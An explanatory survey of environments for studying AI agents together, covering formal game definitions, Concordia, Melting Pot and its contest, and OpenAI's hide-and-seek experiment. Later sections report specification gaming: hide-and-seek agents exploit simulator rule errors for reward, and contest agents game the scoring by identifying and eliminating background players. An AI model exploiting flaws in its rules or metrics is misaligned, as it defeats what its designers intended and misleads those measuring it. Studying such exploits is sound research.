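# Coded, learned and narrated environments for studying how AI agents behave together

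## What an environment for several agents consists of

A multi-agent environment is an artificial world in which researchers place two or more AI agents to study how they cooperate, compete or fail together. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a small neural network trained by trial and error or a large language model that describes its intended actions in plain English. The environment is everything else, including the state, which is a full record of the world at one moment. It receives the agents' actions and returns observations, which usually cover only part of the state. Some environments are grids of coloured squares, and others are villages that exist only as text.

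### Two agents and an apple

A simple environment might be a row of five squares, with agent A on square 2, agent B on square 4 and an apple on square 3. Each agent sees its own square and the ones next to it, so both see the apple but not each other. At every step, each agent picks left, right or stay. Whoever enters the apple's square gets the apple, and a new one grows there ten steps later.

In the next step, A chooses to move right and B chooses to move left at the same time, so both try to enter square 3. The designer needs a rule for this conflict, such as a fair coin toss in which the winner moves onto square 3 and takes the apple while the loser stays put. If A wins, the new state has A on square 3, B on square 4, no apple, and a counter at ten. Each agent now sees the other, but neither sees the counter. Both choose again based on what they have seen so far, and the process repeats.

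The result of A's choice depended on B's choice, so a rule that handles one agent's action at a time is not enough. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) describes the standard model, in which the agents act at the same time and the state changes in response to their joint action. The designer also chose what each agent could see. Under the textbook definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an observation may or may not include what the other agents did.

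*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a fuller version of this orchard, with two players on a two-dimensional grid where apples grow back after a fixed delay. Each player sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, has eight actions, and plays for 1,000 steps. One action fires a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while.

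### The formal object

A compact definition comes from Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Their paper describes the Concordia Contest, a 2024 competition in which language-model agents met unfamiliar partners. It models the rules of a world as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards:

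$$E = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, p \rangle, \qquad p: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{O})$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible states. In the apple row, a state lists two positions, whether the apple is there, and the counter.
- $\mathcal{O} = O_1 \times \dots \times O_n$ is the set of joint observations. Each element is a list with one observation for every agent.
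- $\mathcal{A} = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of joint actions. Two agents with three actions each have nine of them.
- $\Delta(X)$ stands for the set of probability distributions over a set $X$.
- $p$ is the transition function. Given a state and a joint action, it returns a probability for every possible pair of next state and joint observation.

When the agents clash over the apple, $p$ assigns probability ½ to A winning and ½ to B winning, and each outcome includes what both agents then see. Each of the other eight joint actions from that state has one certain outcome.

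$E$ does not include the agents. Agent $i$ is represented by its policy $\pi_i$, a rule that turns the agent's history of observations and actions into a probability for each action open to it. The policy needs the whole history because a single observation is often not enough. For example, an agent that saw the apple vanish can count the ten steps itself, even though it cannot observe the counter.

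Older definitions split $p$ in two. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which presents a suite of coded worlds with trained partners, defines a transition function for the state alone and a separate observation function for each player's view. The difference is mostly one of notation, since storing the latest observations in the state recovers the split form.

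The more consequential difference is in rewards. The Melting Pot definition includes a function that gives every player a numerical reward after every transition, because reinforcement learning trains agents to increase their reward. In the 2017 orchard, a player gets a reward of 1 for an apple and neither player gets a reward for a hit with the beam, so any incentive to shoot has to come from the apples. Smith and colleagues leave this function out of the world and use a separate score, $s(G, \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the strategy under test and $G$ is the scenario, meaning the rules together with the partners and the mix of the two groups. The score depends on the share of agents in the resulting population that play jointly cooperative strategies. Two researchers could therefore run the same $E$ and score it in opposite ways, so whether an agent did badly always depends on both $E$ and $s$.

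### Writing the transition function, learning it, or asking for it

The definition doesn't specify where $p$ comes from. In a **coded environment**, people write it as a program, which would take a few dozen lines for the apple row. The program determines what happens in that world, so a bug in the line with the coin toss would be part of the world's rules.

In a **learned environment** $p$ is a neural network, also called a world model. Its builders record play, then train the network to predict what happens next, given the situation and the agents' actions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, call the coded route symbolic synthesis and the network route neural synthesis. They subdivide neural synthesis by whether the network works with pixels, words or latent representations (compressed internal codes). A network could get the apple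 row wrong for two reasons. The recorded observations never contain the counter, so the network has to infer the ten-step delay from the times at which apples came back. And if the two agents seldom entered the same square in the recordings, the network has few coin tosses to learn from.

In a **narrated environment** a general language model decides what each action causes. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, built the software library Concordia on this idea. A component called the game master, after the storyteller in tabletop role-playing games, works through four questions: what the state of the world is, what event results from a player's attempt, what the players observe of it, and how it changes grounded variables, which are quantities such as money that the system tracks explicitly.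 The event comes from

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

where, confusingly, $p$ now stands for the language model. The symbol $\mathbf{z}_t$ is a set of short texts that describe the current world, $f^e$ joins them into a prompt, $a_t$ is the attempted action, and $e_t$ is a sampled sentence such as "A reaches the apple first". A second call of the same form produces each player's observation, and a player who noticed nothing gets none. Nobody wrote a coin toss and nobody supplied recordings of this world. The outcome rests on whatever the model absorbed from text about how such situations go.

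In this equation, the game master produces an event for each single action, whereas the transition function in the formal definition above takes all actions at once. If A and B both grab for the apple, the outcome could depend on whose attempt the game master processes first, unless something resolves the conflict. Vezhnevets and colleagues list resolving such conflicts among the game master's duties. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the library, describes separate engines for simultaneous, turn-based and fully asynchronous play.

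The three kinds also mix. Components in the 2025 version combine ordinary Python code with calls to a language model, usually within one environment. Code could track the number of apples while the narrator determines how B's complaint sounds to A. For many systems, it makes more sense to classify each quantity in the state as coded, learned or narrated than to classify the whole system.

### The model that plays an agent and the model that plays the world

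A narrated environment can use a language model both to generate an agent's actions and to narrate events. In Concordia, an agent's action comes from $a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$, which has nearly the same form as the formula for events. However, the game master treats the agent's sentence as an attempt, while everyone treats the game master's sentence as fact. A single language model can fill both roles, given different prompts.

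The agents and the world remain separate parts, and a researcher can replace either one alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that keeps failing at negotiation. A researcher can replace its planning component, leave the world unchanged, and see whether the failure goes away. The Concordia Contest used this separation to make the competition fair. Entrants submitted only the code wrapped around the language model, and every agent ran on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a stronger model. A researcher can also keep the agents fixed and change the narrator. If the agents then behave differently, part of the original finding depended on the old narrator.

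Partners complicate this tidy division. One agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, as Leibo and colleagues put it in the Melting Pot paper. Suppose B goes for the apple with probability $q$. If A goes right, A gets the apple with probability

$$(1 - q) + \tfrac{q}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

which is 0.6 for $q = 0.8$. As far as A's apples are concerned, B might as well be a rule under which the fruit slips away four times in ten. Melting Pot uses this step in general form. Averaging over the actions of fixed partners turns a game for $N$ players into a smaller game for the agents under test alone (if the partners have memories, those become part of the state). Its authors call the rules and setting the substrate, the fixed partners the background population, and the two together a scenario.

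The trick works only if the partners have stopped learning. In the 2017 apple game, both players learned at once, so the environment each one faced kept changing as the other learned.

### Social dilemmas

A game without payoffs has no conflict of interest. The smallest game with them has two players with two choices each. In the table, player A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
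|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have customary letters: $R = 3$ for mutual cooperation, $P = 1$ for mutual defection, $S = 0$ for the cooperator whose partner defects, and $T = 4$ for that defector. Leibo and colleagues (2017) call a game a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if players are tempted to defect by greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. The condition $2R > T + S$ means that players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

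This table is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has both temptations. Whatever B does, A gets one more by defecting, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of 3. Chicken has only greed. In Stag Hunt, which has only fear, a player has reason to defect only if they expect the partner to defect. So the usual summary, that each player gains by not cooperating while all lose if nobody cooperates, fits the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly and the other two only in part. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates the conditions separately for each player ($R_i > P_i$ and so on), which covers players with unequal payoffs. All three games are mixed-motive, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

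In an orchard game, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action. The 2017 paper gives a procedure for finding the dilemma in such a game. The experimenter picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often a player fires the beam, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and policies above the upper one count as defecting. The experimenter then runs each pairing of the two kinds, enters the long-run rewards in a two-by-two payoff matrix, and checks whether they satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma. The result depends on the chosen measure, and policies between the thresholds are left unclassified. For the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues instead divided the strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones when they designed the scenarios.

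### What counts as emergent

Researchers often run such environments hoping to see something they did not build in. A chapter of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift from asking how agents perform within a given structure to asking what overall structure emerges from their local interactions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) strictly defines a behaviour as emergent if a whole made of interacting parts shows it and no part shows it alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to. This definition excludes mere accumulation, such as two agents emptying an orchard twice as fast as one. It also excludes a single agent learning to use tools under pressure from rivals, though other authors call that emergent. A broader definition that covers both usages is a pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and that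 nobody wrote into the agents or the rules. If A and B come to alternate at the apple tree, the pattern is emergent unless the program bars the last winner from taking the next apple.

Language-model agents raise two difficulties. First, their training data may already describe the pattern, which makes it hard to establish that nobody wrote it into the agents. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that this data includes countless papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so asking a model to play the game proves little. Second, agents can look coordinated when each is only reacting to the same signal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a statistical test that uses information theory to separate this spurious coupling in time from contributions that complement one another and matter for the group's performance. Riedl applies the test to a guessing game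 in which the agents cannot talk to each other and receive minimal feedback on the group as a whole.

### Agents, partners or environment

When a run fails, the cause may lie in the agent under test, its partners or the environment, and a success rate doesn't show which. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) sorts failures by cause in τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and retail customers, often simulated by a second language model. In one run the agent was at fault because it kept asking for a passenger's date of birth that it had already retrieved. In another the simulated customer was at fault because it approved a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the change.

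*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives an example of a fault in the environment, in which the model of the domain lacks a valid accessibility rule and the agent acts as though the rule did not exist. The paper uses nine labels, including one for the evaluator, where Kantharuban and Mueller use three, and it lets a reviewer name a primary cause and contributing ones.

Reviewers need that allowance because a failure can have more than one cause. In another τ²-Bench run, the simulated customer switched between several identities, and the agent accepted one of the switches and disclosed another person's orders. Kantharuban and Mueller attribute this failure to the agent, which seems right, but a customer that kept to one identity would not have exposed the flaw. Replacing one part at a time helps to locate a cause, but it doesn't always show that a single part is responsible. If the apple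 row has two courteous agents, each of which waits whenever it suspects that the other wants the apple, neither takes it. Replacing either agent with a pushier one solves the problem.

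## Melting Pot: coded worlds with trained partners

In a sequential social dilemma, such as the 2017 apple game, players cooperate or defect through how they act over many steps. Melting Pot, a suite that Leibo and colleagues presented in 2021, contains several of these dilemmas, along with purely competitive games and games in which all players want the same thing.

One of its worlds, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, stretches the old payoff table over time. Eight players walk around a map and pick up green items, which stand for cooperation, or red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, the program compares what the two are carrying:

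$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A\, v_{\text{col}}, \qquad r_{\text{col}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A^{T} v_{\text{col}}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the number of items of colour $i$ that a player holds, $v$ is the resulting mix, and $A$ contains the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma table above. The row player is the one that fired. A player with three green items and one red counts as three-quarters cooperator. If it fires at a player with one green and three red, it gets a reward of 1 and the other player gets 3. The player with the lower reward then drops out for 200 steps and loses its items. Players cannot see what others are carrying, so they have to watch what their future partners pick up.

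### What an agent sees and does

A Melting Pot world is a flat grid of squares, each drawn as a picture of 8 by 8 pixels. At every step an agent receives a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels, covering 11 by 11 squares: nine rows ahead, its own row, one row behind, and five columns to either side. It can step in four directions and turn left or right, and many worlds add another action, such as firing a beam that temporarily removes a player. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps and has between two and sixteen players.

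The agents aren't told the rules. An agent learns that apples are valuable by walking over one and receiving a reward of 1. Learning from rewards can be hard, as it is in Clean Up, a world for seven players. Apples grow in an orchard, and a nearby river collects pollution at a constant rate. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but only a little at a time and only close to where they stand, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard. An agent must learn that cleaning, which earns no reward itself, helps apples grow later in the orchard, even though other players will eat most of them.

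### Commons Harvest

The dilemma in Commons Harvest comes from how apples regrow. Each apple is worth 1. On each step, an eaten apple regrows in its square with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a distance of two squares: 0.025 for three or more, 0.005 for two, 0.001 for one, and 0 for none.

In a plus-shaped patch of five apples with no other apples nearby, all five squares are within two squares of one another, so the chance of regrowth in each empty square depends only on how many apples are left. The last column of the table multiplies that chance by the number of empty squares and by 1,000 steps, ignoring the time players spend walking.

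| Apples left | Chance per step for each empty square | Average wait for one square | Harvest per 1,000 steps if players always eat back to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 40 steps | about 25 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 40 steps | about 50 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps | about 15 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | about 4 |
| 0 | 0 | forever | 0 |

The best level is three apples. Picking down to two reduces the harvest by more than two-thirds, long before the patch dies. A patch with one apple left can recover, but it needs about 250 steps to grow a second apple and about 67 more to grow a third, and everyone has to keep off it throughout. Once the last apple is gone, the chance of regrowth is zero at every square for the rest of the episode, whatever the players do.

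A player alone in this world would have no reason to take the last apple until near the end of the episode. With sixteen players, as in the 2021 open version, each has a reason to take it before somebody else does. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend with its beam. Whoever holds a room can harvest it at a sensible pace, so a hard group problem becomes several easier individual ones, though the players outside get little. In a third version, defending a room takes two players.

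### From training to a score

Melting Pot tests how a group of trained agents copes with players it has never met. The procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers train a population of agents on the substrate, with unlimited access to it and by any method they like. They may even show an agent the other players' rewards during training, although the agent will have to manage without them later. In the original experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps.
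2. They freeze the agents. An agent can still react to what it sees and remembers, but its network no longer changes.
3. The test program fills some of the places with focal agents, which it draws from the trained population, and the rest with members of the background population. If the focal agents are in the majority, the scenario is in resident mode. If they are in the minority, it is in visitor mode.
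4. The program averages the total reward of the focal agents and ignores what the background players earned.

In symbols, with $m$ focal agents and $R_i$ for the total reward of player $i$ over an episode, the score is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Because rewards differ greatly between worlds, the researchers rescale each result so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. Their reference points are an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario.

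The random draw in the third step matters because agents that train together can specialise. Suppose seven agents learn to play Clean Up with two full-time cleaners and five full-time harvesters, and do well in training. Leibo and colleagues run a universalization test, in which copies of one randomly drawn agent fill every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The draw picks a harvester with probability 5/7, in which case nobody cleans and the apples stop growing. Something similar happened in a world about chemical reactions, where one algorithm scored well in training but badly in universalization because some of its agents had specialised.

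### Making the partners

Leibo and colleagues say that writing a new test world takes about as much work as writing a new computer game. Changing the partners in an existing world takes much less work, and reinforcement learning can automate most of it.

A designer decides how the partner should behave and picks a reward that will produce that behaviour. This is easier than the problem the focal agents face, because the designer can reward events inside the program, such as one player hitting another, while a focal agent has only pixels and its own reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of visitor trained for Commons Harvest. The pacifists received a penalty every time they used the beam. The aggressive bots had no special reward, but they trained alongside others that earned extra for shooting, and they became quick to fire and good at dodging.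 Both kinds overharvest. In each scenario, two visitors join five focal agents, which have to pick sparingly and drive the visitors away from the patches, shooting them if necessary.

When no single reward produces the right behaviour, the designers train a network that takes a goal as an extra input, switching the goal at random during training and rewarding the network for following it. A short Python script then chooses the goals during play. Such scripts suit partners that reciprocate. In Coins, two players collect coins in two colours, and taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces the other player's reward by 2. The generous partner tolerates two such coins, but if the other player takes a third within 150 steps, it collects coins of both colours for the next 150. The harsh partner retaliates after a single coin. Some partners take almost no extra work to make. For example,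 the "semi-skilled apprentice chef" in the cooking games is the skilled chef at an earlier point in training.

Finally, the designers run each candidate with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and throw out those that do not behave as intended.

### Two versions and their baselines

The second version, released in 2022, more than doubled the number of worlds.

| | Melting Pot (2021) | Melting Pot 2.0 (2022) |
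|---|---|---|
| Substrates | 21 | over 50 |
| Scenarios | about 85 | over 250 |
| Players | full support only if all have the same kinds of observation and action | roles, each with its own observations and actions |
| Baseline training runs per substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Baselines, best first | V-MPO, OPRE, A3C | ACB, V-MPO, OPRE |

The second version of Melting Pot has over 256 scenarios, according to Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023), who present *marl-jax*, a software package for training and testing such populations.

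All the baselines except OPRE, which is designed for games with several players, are general learning algorithms. ACB, which ranked first in 2022, is a renamed and modified version of A3C, which ranked last in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason for the improvement is PopArt, which rescales rewards so that the same settings work in worlds with large and small payoffs. In 2021 only V-MPO had it. If they are right, the change at the top of this ranking for social generalization came from rescaling rewards and had little to do with partners.

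Prosocial agents, which share their rewards with the group during training, did worse overall than selfish agents in both versions. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned anything significantly better than random play. In the 2021 version of Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial algorithms matched their selfish counterparts in training but fell close to random in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors exploited them. In the second version, prosocial agents were among the best in Stag Hunt.

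Agapiou and colleagues warn that some of the rescaled scores are misleading. In Coins, random play does so badly that every other agent looks good by comparison, although none of them learned to cooperate. In one kind of cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the skilled chef's way while they interfered. In more than a dozen scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play, so a score near 1 there does not mean that an agent has solved the scenario.

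In later tests by Mehta and colleagues, results depended heavily on the world. OPRE beat IMPALA, a more general algorithm, in all five scenarios of a rock-paper-scissors game but lost to it in all ten scenarios of the Prisoner's Dilemma. All of these scores are now dated. They come from small networks that learned each world from scratch, with little tuning, and Agapiou and colleagues offered theirs only as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve.

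### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that drew over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Each team had to supply agents for four worlds: Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game for sixteen players, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for reward and can permanently eliminate one another by shooting. Teams developed their agents on 22 public scenarios. The final round used 51 scenarios, with 80 episodes each, whose partners the teams could not inspect. Of the 23 teams in that round, eight beat the best older baseline.

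The winning entry was a set of handwritten programs, one for each world, and involved no learning. In Territory: Rooms, its agents opened with a fixed routine of turning and firing the claiming beam. They took any neighbour that did not do the same to be a background player and hunted it from then on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred red items, which stand for defection. In Clean Up, they walked to the west wall and lined up, and at step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners while the others went to pick apples. This got around the protocol's penalty for specialists, because the agents divided the work after the test had begun.

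Another team, which did use a trained network, added a similar recognition routine for Territory: Rooms. Telling teammates from strangers made sense under the contest's scoring rule, which counted only the focal agents' reward. But teams with high scores often left the background players badly off, especially when their agents ran on handwritten rules. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background player and then share the territory. The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered handwritten agents.

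Leibo and colleagues had already proposed a better measure in 2021, which was to record the background players' average reward and how evenly it was spread. In most worlds, background players earned more when they played with prosocial agents, usually without their rewards becoming less equal. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues recommended using several measures of social welfare. They also concluded that they should have ranked the teams world by world, since the top two had won by excelling in a few worlds despite doing very badly in others.

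Did the high scorers cooperate better? Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to find out from the contest data. The organisers had tagged every scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1 - \delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_j \lambda_{ij}$$

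The switch $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if test $i$ makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. The entry's ability to meet that demand is $\theta_j$, $\rho$ is a base chance of success when the demand is absent, and $\Lambda_i$ is the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the terms are multiplied, an entry can't make up for poor reciprocity by being good at forgiveness.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well where the tagged abilities were not needed. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. Tešić and colleagues, all five of whom are also authors of the contest report, find it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

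That seems likely, given what the winning program did, but the model alone is weak evidence for it. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, and several of the original sixteen always occur together. Seven remained after removing duplicates and demands that were not associated with lower scores. Because so few demands are present at a time, the base chance has to account for much of an entry's average score, so a high scorer would tend to get a high base chance whatever its skill consisted of. The analysis also leaves out the differences between worlds and reports ability profiles only for entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well.

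### Strangers in a familiar place

Agapiou and colleagues state that Melting Pot mostly tests generalization to new partners, not to new physical worlds. If the map changed along with the partners, an agent might fail because it could not find the apples, and its score would not show whether it can deal with strangers. But a good result in one world does not show that the agent would do well in another. An agent that has learned restraint in Commons Harvest might not clean a river, and its policy may not even run in another substrate, where the possible observations and actions can differ.

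The choice of partners is a bigger problem for the claim. In tests by Mehta and colleagues, one trained population averaged about 92 when its members played each other in a world called Externality Mushrooms. In the four test scenarios for that world, it scored 548, 13, 293 and 38. An average of those four scores depends heavily on which partners the designers thought of and how many scenarios they gave each. The designers also made many of the partners with the same algorithms they were testing. The 2021 paper motivates the suite with self-driving cars that must share the road with human drivers, but the background populations contain no humans, and the scores don't show how closely the bots' behavior resembles that of humans.

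Hiding the partners for the contest's final round helped only a little, because the organisers drew them from the same distribution as the public ones and afterwards suspected that the two sets had been too similar. A high score therefore shows that a population copes with a certain range of bots in a world it knows well. This is still more than a training score can show, as became clear when the prosocial agents in Stag Hunt met defectors. The Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, applied the idea of testing focal agents in unseen social situations to language-model agents.

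Many researchers who use Melting Pot leave out the unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), on agents that learn predictive models, uses only the original games for training and evaluation. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Commons Harvest, Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether a single network can play characters with recognisably different personalities, which is more about style than cooperation.

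*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) uses the suite to compare training methods. One variant of its new method reaches a normalised return of 100% in three games (Clean Up, a cooking game and a coordination game), while MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, averages 89.8%. The weakest method gets exactly 0 in all three, so the scale probably runs from the worst method in the comparison to the best, and 100% would not mean that the new agents have mastered Clean Up.

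*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original purpose by training a single agent to adapt to unfamiliar teammates and opponents. The agent stores records of how others behaved, retrieves those that resemble the current situation, and uses them to generate settings for its own policy network. It did better than earlier methods on Melting Pot, StarCraft battles and a cooking game. The test was also more demanding than the contest, because the task and the surroundings could change along with the partners.

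## Hide-and-seek: new strategies and exploited physics errors

Melting Pot keeps the partners fixed during a test. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, both sides of a game learned throughout, because the researchers wanted to see what each would drive the other to do. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that two teams playing hide-and-seek went through six strategies in turn. The researchers had expected the fourth to be the last.

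### The arena

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how solid bodies move and collide. Each arena has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. It also has randomly generated rooms and walls, which agents cannot move.

Each agent is a simulated sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine in a single step:

- To move, it applies a force to its own body along the floor, or a twist that turns it.
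- To grab, it attaches the closest object to itself for as long as it keeps the action switched on.
- To lock, it fixes an object in place. Only its own team can unlock that object.

Unlike Melting Pot agents, which see pictures, the hide-and-seek agents receive the positions and velocities of objects and other agents as numbers. Each agent receives these only for things that are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and not behind a wall. It also has 30 range sensors that point in all directions.

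A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. In each of the other 144 steps, the teams receive

$$r_{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker sees any hider} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{seekers}} = -\,r_{\text{hiders}}$$

Every member of a team gets the same reward, so one exposed hider lowers the reward for all the hiders. Agents also get a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. They get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

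### Self-play as a source of new problems

In self-play, an agent trains against opponents that use its current policy or earlier versions of it. Here one network controlled every agent on both teams, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Baker and colleagues trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, while limiting how far the policy can change at once. A second network, used only in training, estimated future reward from the full state, including what the agents could not see. When the researchers hid that extra information from the second network, the agents never got past the third strategy on the same computing budget.

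A seeker has little use for a ramp while the hiders stand in the open. Once the hiders have shut themselves in a fort, seekers that keep chasing get −1 at every step, while a seeker that happens to drag a ramp to the wall and climb over gets +1 instead. Training then strengthens the actions that led there. The rules stay the same, but each side's progress gives the other a new task. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, a term from a manifesto that Leibo and others at DeepMind had published earlier that year.

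### Six strategies

| Strategy | What the agents do | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | from early on |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | about 110 million |
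| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | about 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | about 458 million |

These figures are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from the paper. Elsewhere, the paper reports that agents with the standard settings reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training. In Thor Benson's article *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Baker says the games took five days in all, with about 4,000 running in parallel.

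The hiders also learned to share the work. When they built a fort, they often fetched a box each, and teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider. But their reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box.

How far agents progress through the six strategies depends on the arena. With random rooms and walls, all six appeared, even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents developed four. With no walls and one agent on each side, only two appeared, and the hider ran away carrying a box as a shield. The amount of play used for each training update also mattered. The standard batch was 64,000 short chunks of play, and runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never reached ramp defence. Baker and colleagues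 credit simple rules and competition for the result, which is fair, though it also depended on the variety of generated arenas and the large amount of computing used in training. They don't expect a seventh strategy to appear in this environment without changes to it.

### Riding a box

A person who stands on a crate and pulls at its edges will not get anywhere, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet against it cancel out. In the hide-and-seek program, an agent moves because the program applies an outside force $F$ to its body, and the rule does not check whether the agent is touching the ground. If the agent has grabbed the box beneath it, the two move together. Leaving friction aside,

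$$(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\, a = F$$

where $m$ stands for mass and $a$ for acceleration. For the person on the crate, $F$ is zero. The agent picks its own $F$, so the box glides wherever the agent steers it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, calls this a bug in the physics simulator. But the explanation it quotes from the researchers suggests that the simulator, MuJoCo, moved the bodies correctly under the force it was given, and that the mistake was in the rule that supplied the force.

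Other exploits did use errors in the engine. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, which put the ramp permanently out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to the technology news site Packt Hub, which listed the surprises OpenAI had described.

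The arena had no boundary in early builds. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, hidden behind it. But according to the captions that Packt Hub reproduces, this happened in rare cases. The researchers responded by walling in the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it.

The paper's discussion section lists box surfing among the behaviours that future environments should avoid, yet surfing and the defence against it are two of the six strategies in the paper's main result. Quanta Magazine reports that the other four did not surprise the team.

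### What the program says and what its author meant

The program determines what every action does, but its designers write the rules with certain situations in mind. Applying a force along the floor is a sensible way to move a sphere that is on the floor, but the rule fails when a seeker is on top of a box. This hardly happened until training had passed 100 million games, because the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and a seeker has reason to climb onto a box beside a ramp at the far edge of the arena only after the hiders have learned to lock the ramps there. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that designers leave many constraints unwritten because a human player would respect them anyway, whereas an agent is bound only by the constraints that somebody has implemented.

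The number of games also matters. Suppose a flaw shows up by chance in one game in a million. A tester who plays a thousand games has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. In 458 million games it shows up about 458 times, and if it earns reward, the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely each time. Reinforcement learning is therefore a thorough way to find places where the program differs from what its author intended, provided the difference earns reward.

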